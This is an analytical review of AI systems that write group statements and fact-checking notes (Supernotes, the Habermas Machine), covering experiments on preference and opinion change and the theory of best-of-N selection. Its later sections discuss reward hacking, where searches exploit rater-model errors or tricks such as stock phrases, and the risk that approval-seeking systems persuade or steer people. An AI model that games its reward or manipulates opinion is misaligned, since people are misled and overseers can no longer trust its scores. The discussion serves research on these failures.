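When both texts drew on the same volunteers' notes, the jury could only choose between ways of presenting the same material. De and colleagues take the 59.1% in that row as evidence that the jury finds the more helpful wording. But the interval reaches down to 50%, which would mean no preference. The difference between 59.1% and 62.4% is far too small to show that choosing the right notes matters more than choosing the right words. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if every comparison were independent, but 20 people made 20 choices each. If some of them preferred longer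 or plainer notes, the true uncertainty is larger.

The 61.5% win rate probably overstates how much the search adds to a single good draft. Someone who wanted just one draft would give the model all the notes. The model wrote the random draft from whatever subset it happened to get, at a setting that makes its output more varied, which put that draft at somewhat of a disadvantage. The draft may also have skipped the filters, which are part of the scoring stage that this experiment removed. If 8% of the random drafts had a bad link and participants rejected all of them, the Supernote's win rate against the rest would be about 58%.

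However, the random drafts benefited from a prompt that the researchers had chosen using the rater model. With a cruder prompt, the search would have had more room to improve on the random drafts.

The result is close to the search's win rate of about 59% over a single draft in 2022. This agreement is some evidence that the benefit carries over to other settings, because the writer, the rater model, the aggregation rule, the task and the country were all different. The result also covers a case the earlier study didn't test, a writer that had only a prompt. De and colleagues searched over 100 drafts instead of 16, but participants' preference for the winner was hardly stronger. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show how much the extra drafts helped, but it gives no reason to expect a lot from a bigger pool.

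### Splitting the credit between drafting and selection

Subtracting one win rate from the other does not show how many of the Supernotes' 75 points are due to selection, because the two rates are against different opponents. Comparing a random draft with the best existing note would show this, but De and colleagues did not run that comparison.

The two published rates don't show how often the random draft would have beaten the existing note. Even if every participant could put the three texts in a consistent order, and both experiments had used the same people and posts, the figure could be anywhere between 14% and 100%. At the upper end, people would prefer any machine-written summary to any volunteer's note, and the jury would only be choosing the summary people liked most. Most drafts would be worse than the volunteer's note at the lower end, and the jury would be picking out the few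 good ones.

A best guess needs an extra assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, as in the Habermas Machine. It puts all three texts on one scale, where the distance between two of them is the log-odds that people prefer the better one:

$$\ln\frac{0.752}{0.248} \approx 1.11, \qquad \ln\frac{0.615}{0.385} \approx 0.47$$

The Supernote is 1.11 units above the existing note and 0.47 above the random draft, which puts the random draft 0.64 above the existing note. On these numbers, an unselected draft would beat the best existing note about 65% of the time. Drafting would account for nearly 60% of the Supernotes' advantage and selection for a little over 40%. Sampling error alone means selection's share could be anywhere from roughly a quarter to three fifths. The assumption of a single scale may also be wrong, because people might like a volunteer's note for its bluntness and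 a Supernote for its thoroughness.

Still, both parts probably contribute, and a single prompted draft probably provides more than half of the benefit. A platform that couldn't afford to build a rater model would lose some of that benefit by showing the first draft, but perhaps less than the headline figure of 75% suggests.

### Which posts got in

A post entered the main experiment only if the rater model had scored its Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.40. The 75.2% therefore describes posts where the model had already predicted that the Supernote would win. That is a reasonable test of a system that would offer no Supernote on the other posts, but De and colleagues don't report how many posts failed this screen, so readers can't tell how much of the 91% problem Supernotes would solve.

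The three-note requirement excludes more posts. Mohammadi and colleagues counted about 1.61 million notes on 1.02 million posts, an average of 1.6 per post, so at most three in ten posts can have three or more notes. The true share must be lower because some posts have dozens. Most posts without a displayed note have too few notes for this version of the system to use.

The post also keeps spreading during the wait for a third note. De and colleagues accept this and suggest regenerating the Supernote whenever a new note arrives. The "best existing note" in the comparison was only the best at an early moment, and a volunteer may have written a better one later that day.

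The Supernotes were at a disadvantage because the system read only the text of the posts. Of the 100 posts, 59 also contained images, which the participants could see in the screenshots.

### Paid raters away from X

The participants were paid to rate the notes, while contributors on X choose what to rate and may scroll past. Li and Bakker warn that crowdworkers in such tests may answer partly according to what they think the study expects. Participants got some hints of this before they started, when they read a short description of an effective note based on X's writing tips. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini relied on similar guidelines, so participants were judging the notes by standards that the model had been instructed to meet. This may have inflated its win over the volunteers' notes, though it matters less for the second experiment, in which both texts came from the same prompt.

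The participants also did not know that a machine had written one of the notes. De and colleagues say that X should label Supernotes as AI-generated, but they didn't test whether people would still prefer them with that label.

X has since brought AI into Community Notes in a different way. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for outside AI writers that opened in June 2025 and a feature from February 2026 in which X's own model drafts notes and revises them after feedback. Human contributors rate the notes in both cases.

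### Helpful and accurate

Nobody in either experiment checked whether the Supernotes were true. Participants rated the Supernotes' sources as better and could open the links, but the median participant finished the survey in 25.5 minutes. Even ignoring the instructions and the ten extra notes, that leaves about two minutes per post to read the post and two notes, answer six questions about each note, and choose between them. Few can have had time to read a source such as a court ruling too, so their ratings of source quality mostly reflect how the sources looked.

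The rater model may have learned the same weakness from its training ratings. *Beyond the Crowd* (2026), a study of health notes, found that voters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy. A jury that imitates those voters and chooses from a hundred drafts has many chances to pick one that is fluent but wrong. The ban on new links and new facts limits how far a Supernote can depart from the volunteers' notes, but it doesn't help when those notes are wrong.

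## Experiments on whether people change their minds

Suppose someone opposes the tax on sugary drinks at the start of a session and somewhat supports it an hour later. The group statement may have persuaded them, but they have also learned what the other members think, put their own view into words, criticized a draft and answered the same survey question twice. Any of these could change their answer. An experiment can show that the statement caused the change only if it has a comparison group that did everything else.

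### Asking the same question twice

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these steps separately. In the experiment, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some watched an irrelevant video, some wrote answers to three questions about their reasoning, and some talked to a chatbot that asked similar questions without arguing for a side. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it with their group by text, and rated it a third time.

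| Before the discussion | Changed their rating by then | Average shift by then | Average shift by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Questions from a chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

More than one person in six gave a different answer after watching the video, which had nothing to do with the policy. Some had presumably kept thinking about the briefing, and others may just have picked a neighbouring point on the scale. A before-and-after study without a control group like this one would count all of them as having changed their minds.

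Writing alone added little, and the writers' positions were slightly more extreme than those of the people who had watched the video. More people shifted their positions after the chatbot's questions, but participants in that condition then shifted less during the discussion, and by the end the three conditions no longer differed.

Repeating a survey can also make people look more united. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. Both polls had control groups that only took the surveys, and even these groups' answers moved closer together on nearly every question. The median fall in variance was 6.8% in the 2022 poll and 5.8% in the 2023 poll.

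### Groups before and after the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their positions immediately before and immediately after the whole session, which lasted about an hour and covered three questions. Participants rated a claim such as "Taxes are too high", and the researchers calculated an index of group agreement from the numbers on each side:

$$\text{group agreement} = \frac{|\text{number who agree} - \text{number who disagree}|}{\text{size of group}} \times 100$$

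A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20, a 4 to 1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of participants. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side adds 40 points, so a rise of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The agreement index doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it doesn't change when a member softens from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

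Participants' own reports also suggest modest movement. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view had not changed, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. For many of them, the statement may have been a better wording of what they already thought.

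To check whether seeing other people's opinions was enough, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups changed by −0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1, and the contrast with the machine's groups was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.006). These people had also written an opinion and answered the survey twice, so neither of those steps explains the machine's result, and nor does reading what others wrote. (This doesn't contradict the narrowing that Goyal and colleagues found in their control groups, because people can move closer on a scale without changing sides.)

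The control still leaves several explanations open, because the groups that used the machine read several statements, criticized one, and read revised versions. Nobody has isolated the effect of criticizing on people's positions. The label may also matter, because a text presented as the group's opinion makes it clearer to a dissenter that they are outnumbered than four separate paragraphs do.

Tessler and colleagues also found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly had moved further towards the other members' starting positions. They suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift. People who were already moving towards the others' positions may equally have liked the statement more. In an exploratory analysis, they found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a shared statement that the group likes may have this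 effect whoever writes it.

The results on position change are for the complete system, so they don't show whether a statement chosen from sixteen drafts changes more minds than a single draft would.

### Towards the majority

A group can become less divided because its members meet in the middle or because the minority gives way. In the main experiments of Tessler and colleagues, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26%. Random changes of answer would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since the majority has more members who could switch by accident. So the shift towards the majority is probably real, although it is not strong. It appeared even though the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

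A Dutch experiment raises the possibility that seeking consensus makes this pull worse. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had groups of four discuss two climate policies: compulsory home energy improvements and more offshore wind power. In one session, an AI facilitator summarized the common ground and suggested compromises. In the other, it introduced a perspective missing from the discussion, drawn from a national survey of over 12,000 people, and backed it with evidence.

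With the consensus-seeking facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy at the start. With the other facilitator, most groups became more moderate, mainly because fewer people followed the group's lean rather than because more moved against it. The experiment had only 16 participants, all students on one master's course, which is too few to show that either facilitator had an effect. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive.

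Xia and colleagues' definition of polarization is useful, though, because the Habermas Machine's successes can count as failures under it. When a group goes from 3–1 against a policy to 4–0 against it, the index of group agreement doubles from 50 to 100. The group has also polarized by their definition, because it has moved further in its initial direction. If every small group united behind its own majority, people would agree more within each group, but the groups could end up further apart from one another.

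### Nine questions in a representative sample

The virtual citizens' assembly is a partial check on this, because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. Tessler and colleagues found that opinion across the groups shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Before | After | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% agree | 75% agree | strong (p < 0.001) |
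| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% agree | 51% agree | strong (p < 0.001) |
| Encourage national pride | 42% agree | 57% agree | marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% agree | 85% agree | marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% agree | 80% agree | marginal (p < 0.05) |
| Free childcare for all from birth | 33% disagree | 41% disagree | not distinguishable from chance |

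Opinion on Brexit did not move at all, and views on the retirement age and the value of the internet showed no clear shift. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Because they tested nine questions, the three marginal results could easily be due to chance.

Shifts of 12 and 15 points are large for a session conducted entirely in writing. But the assembly had no comparison group that only answered the survey twice, so the shifts can't all be attributed to the machine. In Li and colleagues' study, average opinion moved against two of the three policies whether participants had prepared with a chatbot, a writing exercise or a video.

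Both of the strongest shifts were in a liberal direction, which could mean that the language model was slanting the statements. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place each statement and each member's opinion on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then checked whether groups whose statements fell more often on the "agree" side of the members' median opinion moved more towards agreement. They found no reliable link (slope 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.15). They also found none in a similar test in the main experiments, for statements that leaned towards the majority (slope 0.06, standard error 0.07, p = 0.37).

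These tests make a large steering effect less likely, but they can't exclude a moderate one. If the variables are plain fractions, the margin of error in the assembly runs from about −3 to +25 points. At the upper end, the share of members who moved towards "agree" would have been 25 points higher in a group whose statements all leaned that way than in a group whose statements all leaned the other way. The text scores were also noisy, which hides real associations. For participants' own paragraphs, the scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions those people reported. The scores also measure only which side a text is on, so they can't show whether every draft left out a particular argument.

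### When people talk to each other directly

Goyal and colleagues studied whether discussion in deliberative polls changes who agrees with whom, which the index of group agreement doesn't measure. If everyone moves two points towards "agree", average opinion changes, but each person keeps their place relative to the others. The researchers measured how well people keep their places using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. If you pick two participants at random, the chance that they are in the same order before and after discussion is (1 + τ)/2.

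In the 2022 poll, which covered 32 countries, about 65 of every 100 pairs in the control group kept their order, compared with about 62 among those who deliberated. In 2023 the figures were 69 and 66. The difference is small but consistent, since the deliberators reordered more on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. Even in the control group, which only took the survey twice, more than three pairs in ten swapped places.

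Deliberation sometimes widened disagreement. In the 2022 poll, the variance of opinion grew on 28 of the 71 questions among deliberators, compared with two in the control group. Views came closer together on most of the other questions. Good discussion can evidently show people that they disagree more than they thought, so a fall in division alone doesn't show that a discussion went well. Tessler and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the same measures for the citizens' assembly.

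*Using Arguments to Persuade* reports an experiment on rent control in which 26% of the sample changed their vote. Participants were less likely to change their vote when more of their chat partners shared their view.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models, either about policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered or about travel. People who discussed the policies tended to shift in the same direction as the polls' participants had, unlike those who discussed travel. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same (+0.03 points on a ten-point scale), whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls.

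### Approval that the system helps to produce

All this complicates the approval figures for group statements. People rate a statement after reading it. If reading it moves them towards it, some of the approval did not exist until the system created it:

$$\text{approval after reading} = \text{prior agreement} + \text{shift caused by reading}$$

Suppose a group would rate the content of draft A 5.0 out of 7 on average before reading it, and reading it adds 0.1. Draft B starts at 4.7, but it is more persuasive and adds 0.6, so B ends up at 5.3 and A at 5.1. The rater model learned from ratings that people gave after reading, so if its predictions are good, the search picks B, although A was closer to what the group originally thought. Any search for high approval will favor persuasive drafts as well as representative ones, even if nobody intends it, and a larger candidate pool gives it more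 persuasive drafts to find.

The shift in views probably accounts for a small part of total approval, since participants reported no change of view in most rounds. But the benefit of searching is also small, so modest persuasion could explain a good part of the extra unanimity from the search in 2022. Neither DeepMind study measured how much persuasion contributed.

A fall in division after the session can't settle the matter, because persuasion can also cause one. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that AI chatbots significantly reduced polarization in two preregistered trials with representative American samples. AI persuasion can evidently bring people closer together without anyone drafting a statement for the group.

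(The problem is milder for fact-checking notes. A note is supposed to change what readers believe, and what matters there is whether it is true.)

One reply is that deliberation, as in a citizens' assembly, is meant to change people's minds. Deliberative polls are designed to estimate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this kind of influence plausibly respects people's autonomy, because participants change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse. On this view, the right measure is approval after reading, because prior agreement is uninformed.

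This is a good reply, but it depends on what persuaded people. If a member changes their mind after reading that the tax would pay for school dentists, which another member had proposed, that is deliberation. The survey would record the same shift if they came round because the statement was smoothly written, left out the cost to poor families, and was labelled as the group's opinion, which isn't deliberation.

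Some evidence suggests that reasons help change people's minds when they talk to each other. In a third deliberative poll, with 617 participants from American colleges, Goyal and colleagues found that groups shifted towards the side that speakers supported, and that this link was stronger where speakers gave examples or anecdotes. The link held even for members who had not spoken on that topic. This is a correlation, and people may have spoken in favor of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them. No comparable analysis exists for the Habermas Machine's statements.

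As a different check, Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing the direction in which an AI moves people's opinions with the direction in which a deliberative poll on the same question moved them. A large mismatch would be a reason to investigate. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive because, as they acknowledge, two processes can move opinion the same way by very different means.

### A design that could tell persuasion from steering

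The most direct test would randomize which statement people read. Members of the same group could each get a different draft from the same pool: the winner, one picked at random, or one that takes the other side but has similar predicted approval. Others would read only the members' opinions, or nothing. Everyone would report their position before and after.

If people moved towards whichever draft they were shown, the system would be producing part of the approval it measures. If they moved the same way regardless of the draft, the cause would be something the drafts share, such as the members' reasons. The group that read only the opinions would show whether those reasons change minds without a group statement. Another version of the experiment could list the winning statement's reasons in plain sentences, without calling them the group's view. If this list moved people as far as the polished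 statement did, neither the prose nor the label would have much effect. The researchers could also show everyone the best objection that the statement left out, then ask for their views again. Changes of mind based on a fair account of the arguments should mostly survive this.

In earlier experiments, Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out of the statements, and Tessler and colleagues left out some criticisms. Both reported how people judged the texts, but not whether people's positions moved toward them.

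Cost may be one reason. Going by the margins of error in the Habermas Machine study, detecting a four-point difference in group agreement between two kinds of statement would take very roughly 500 to 1,000 rounds of discussion for each kind. In total, that is at least about as many rounds as the study's three main sets of participants completed. Giving different drafts to members of the same group, and analysing individual positions instead of the group index, would probably reduce that number.

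The test should also include a survey some weeks later. In every experiment described here that tracked positions, the last survey came at the end of the session or event, when the statement or conversation was still fresh. Such changes can last. Li and colleagues cite research in which one-on-one conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But a conversation that answers a person's own objections is a much stronger treatment than a paragraph written for five people, and the participants in the Habermas Machine study may have returned to their old positions within days.

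## Theory: what happens when the search trusts an imperfect prediction

A draft can win the search because people would approve of it or because the rater model overrates it. The search selects only on predicted score, so it can't distinguish the two cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. If every bidder estimates what an item is worth, the highest bid usually comes from someone who guessed too high, and the winner overpays.

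How much this matters depends on the size of the pool and the kind of errors the model makes. Most of the theory comes from work on chatbots and maths problems, where researchers call the scoring model a reward model. A rater model is a reward model for one person.

### With ordinary errors, more drafts help

Let $V$ be a draft's true approval and $X$ the rater model's error, so the predicted score is $U = V + X$. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted scores then have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

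The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted score averages 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.50. To find its true approval, consider all the drafts with the same predicted score $u$. Their expected true approval is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

where the sigmas are the standard deviations of true approval and error. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true approval averages 1.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity and read it as a division of effort: the search spends part of its power on finding better texts and the rest on finding lucky errors.

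| Drafts | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true approval | True approval with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

More drafts always help under these assumptions. Going from 4 drafts to 16 adds about 0.52, and going from 16 to 100 adds about the same amount but takes seven times as many extra drafts. Better predictions also help. Halving the variance of the errors would make a pool of 16 about as good as a pool of 30.

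The forecast is double the actual value in every row. Halving all the predictions would correct this without changing which draft ranks first, so the bias does no harm if the system only has to pick a draft. It matters when the system compares a score with a fixed cutoff, as Supernotes did with 0.40. The notes it chose averaged 0.32 when people rated them.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the winner, chosen from N drafts, beats a fresh draft on the selection score at most N/(N+1) of the time. This limit is 94% for 16 drafts and 99% for 100. In both the 2022 study and the Supernotes study, people preferred the winner only about 60% of the time. Errors in the rater models explain some of this gap, and near-ties between drafts and noise in people's choices probably explain some of the rest.

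### How far the search can move the output

The search changes which texts readers see, and theorists measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the search makes a text, averaged over the texts it might show. A value of 0 means the search changes nothing.

To calculate it, line up everything the writer could produce by predicted score, with position $u$ running from 0 to 1. An ordinary draft is equally likely to land anywhere on this line. The best of N lands at $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, because the other N − 1 drafts must all land lower. The divergence is therefore

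$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 0.64 for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.62 for 100. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the writer has two possible outputs, which are equally likely. A search can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many drafts it uses.

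The bound is nearly exact when the writer rarely produces the same text twice. Statements seldom repeat word for word, but they often take the same position. If half of a writer's drafts support the tax on sugary drinks and half oppose it, choosing a side contributes at most 0.69 in a search over 100 drafts. Any further movement comes from choosing among the drafts on that side.

Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N also has a built-in safety limit, because it can't make any text more than N times as likely as before. If a model writes some bizarre statement once in 10,000 drafts, a search over 16 drafts will select it at most 16 times in 10,000 searches, even if the rater model gives it the highest score.

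### When more drafts make things worse

The table above relied on errors that follow a bell curve and have no connection to what the draft says.

Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high predicted score then almost always comes from an extreme error. Suppose the error is independent of true approval and has a sufficiently heavier tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the required predicted score rises without limit, the expected true approval of the drafts that reach it falls back to the average of all drafts. If the errors are independent and sufficiently thin-tailed, expected true approval keeps rising, provided that true approval has no ceiling.

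They also looked at real reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests thin-tailed errors, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for best-of-N. It proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's expected score can grow no faster than a power of log N. This is reassuring about runaway scores, but true approval can still fail to rise while the score rises slowly.

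For consensus systems, errors tied to something the writer can easily produce are probably a bigger danger than heavy-tailed errors. The simulated ratings in Supernotes have a maximum, and the Habermas Machine turns scores into rankings, so an extremely high score for one person counts as just one first place.

Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a trick, such as a stock phrase, and everything else is as in the table. The trick lowers true approval by one standard deviation but raises the predicted score so much that a draft containing it always wins. The winner's true approval then averages 0.66 with 4 drafts, 0.92 with 16 and 0.14 with 100. It drops at 100 because a pool of that size contains the trick 63% of the time. With 300 drafts, the winner is on average worse than a random draft.

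The prompt or the writer's training can make a trick common before the search begins. If one draft in five had the trick, a pool of only four drafts would contain it 59% of the time. De and colleagues chose their prompt for Supernotes partly by its predicted scores, and this method would also favor a prompt that happened to encourage a trick.

More search can even hurt when all the scores follow bell curves. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study maths and coding problems, where an answer is either correct or incorrect. Correct answers may score higher on average while the scores of incorrect ones vary more. In a small pool, the higher average usually wins. In a large pool, some incorrect answer is likely to have an extreme score. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

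$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $c$ and $w$ stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover comes at about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, it comes at about 260. A small change in how the model scores bad answers can therefore decide whether a pool of 100 is sensible or reckless.

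The same could happen with group statements if the rater model scored unacceptable drafts more erratically than acceptable ones. Yano and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks to future work. Their data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

### Experiments with a model in place of people

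Measuring true approval across thousands of drafts would take an enormous number of human ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues got around this by treating a large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller models on its judgments, searched with the smaller models, and checked the winners against the large one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, true reward followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

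so it rose at first, peaked and then fell. They chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 drafts and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Overoptimization, the name they gave to the decline, was smaller when the scoring model was larger or had more training data.

They blamed the decline mostly on texts unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, a model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Participants in the Habermas Machine study preferred longer statements, so a rater model trained on their rankings could also have learned to reward length.

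*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the current version of this work, proves that in a simplified setting the achievable true gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for people, the scoring models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the search covered as many as 8,192 drafts. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain closely followed a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99.

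This suggests that extra data helps only slightly, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%. It also gives a rough guide to pool size, since $K$ should be about the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the question. By that guide, a search over 16 drafts needs the equivalent of six or seven relevant comparisons, and a search over 100 needs about 37. Bakker and colleagues trained on 10,400 comparisons, though mostly about other questions. A pool of 16 therefore looks modest for their data, if what the model learned from one question applies to others.

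But the stand-in model in these experiments represents only one set of preferences. For five people who disagree, the rater model must infer five sets, each from one paragraph. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their formula on human preferences.

### Softer selection, and a penalty for unfamiliar drafts

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as a decline in true reward beyond some strength of search, while the predicted reward and the KL divergence keep rising. One remedy they test is to pick the winner by a weighted lottery. The chance of picking draft $i$, with predicted score $s_i$, is

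$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{e^{\lambda s_1} + \dots + e^{\lambda s_N}}$$

At λ = 0, every draft is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the random selection approaches ordinary best-of-N. At λ = 1, a draft that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the predictions wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From around 50 drafts onward, true reward was about 10% higher with the best λ than with plain best-of-N. Another test used small reward models trained on preferences with 25% noise in the labels. Where searching with those models reduced true reward, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak.

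Choosing λ requires some true scores, which for a group statement means real people's ratings of drafts at different predicted levels. The method for finding λ relies on a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded true reward. In the trick example, true approval changes direction twice, recovering to about 0.77 with 10,000 drafts, when the search can pick a good draft from the hundred or so that have the trick. For best-of-N, the claim holds if true approval changes direction only once as the predicted score rises.

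A lottery treats two drafts with the same score alike, even if one score is reliable and the other is not. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize drafts that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large error on a new answer means the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so they lower its score in proportion to the error.

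The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best pool size and then with 512 drafts. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, MATH-500 of harder ones, and BBH-Hard of varied reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
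| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, when a bad reward model chose from a large pool of answers, its choices were almost never correct. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best there and on MATH-500, even though Yu and colleagues had trained their penalty for unfamiliar answers only on GSM8K. They also prove that the penalty helps, but only in a simplified linear setting.

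For group statements, penalizing unfamiliar drafts could backfire. The draft that reconciles a divided group may be one that nobody has proposed before, and the penalty would lower its score. The penalty also would not correct a rater model that overrates bland phrases, because those phrases are familiar.

No remedy can fully compensate for a poor rater model or a writer that rarely produces good drafts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for all methods that draw drafts and score them. Suppose only one draft in a hundred is as good as the group needs, and the predictions are typically off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, every such method will fall short of that good draft by at least 0.125 on average. The paper also proves that plain best-of-N gets worse once the pool passes a certain size, and offers a cautious alternative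 that does not.

### Errors that all simulated raters share

A consensus system combines the predictions for several people, which ought to make it more robust. It does help with errors that differ from one person to the next. If each simulated rater's score has an individual error with variance 4, the average over $m$ raters has an error variance of $4/m$. But a single network produces all the predictions, and it is likely to make some of the same mistakes for everyone. If that shared error has a variance of 0.5, the total is

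$$0.5 + \frac{4}{m}$$

With 100 drafts and true approval on the same scale as before, a jury of 5 picks a winner with true approval of 1.65, compared with 2.02 for a jury of 100 and 2.05 for a jury of 10,000. Without the shared error, a jury of 100 would reach 2.46. If a trick causes the shared error, a larger jury can do harm, because drafts with the trick win more reliably when there is less random noise.

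In Supernotes, the simulated jurors differ from one another by only two numbers, so any error that doesn't depend on viewpoint in how the network judges a text affects every juror's rating.

The Community Notes formula filters out most of the rater model's errors that depend on viewpoint, because the viewpoint factor absorbs them. But if the model overrates a note for everybody, the formula attributes the extra helpful ratings to the note itself, because the shared error looks the same in the data as cross-group approval. The Schulze method has the same weakness, since a draft that the model wrongly ranks first for everyone wins every head-to-head contest.

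Overoptimization is a more specific danger here than in ordinary chatbot training, because a search for cross-group approval discards drafts that appeal to one side and keeps those that the model predicts everyone will like. Some of these drafts express real common ground, but others have features that the model doesn't distinguish from it, such as vagueness.

Adding a second rater model would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. This is also a reason to be careful with experiments that use one model to judge another, because they won't reveal the error if both models overrate the same texts.

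### Protecting the group that the model predicts worst

The minimum rule has a different weakness because it scores each draft by only one group's predicted approval. If the rater model predicts that group B will like every draft less than group A does, only the predictions for B affect the choice. The choice then depends entirely on how accurate those predictions are, and B may be a small group with little training data.

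In a simple example with 16 drafts, true approval has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for group A and 1.5 for group B. Approval is measured relative to each group's approval of an average draft. Under the minimum rule, group B's predicted gain is 3.18, but its actual gain is 0.98. Whether averaging the two groups' predictions would serve B better depends on how much the groups agree about which drafts they like.

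| Correlation between the groups' true approval | B's gain, minimum rule | B's gain, average rule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.13 |

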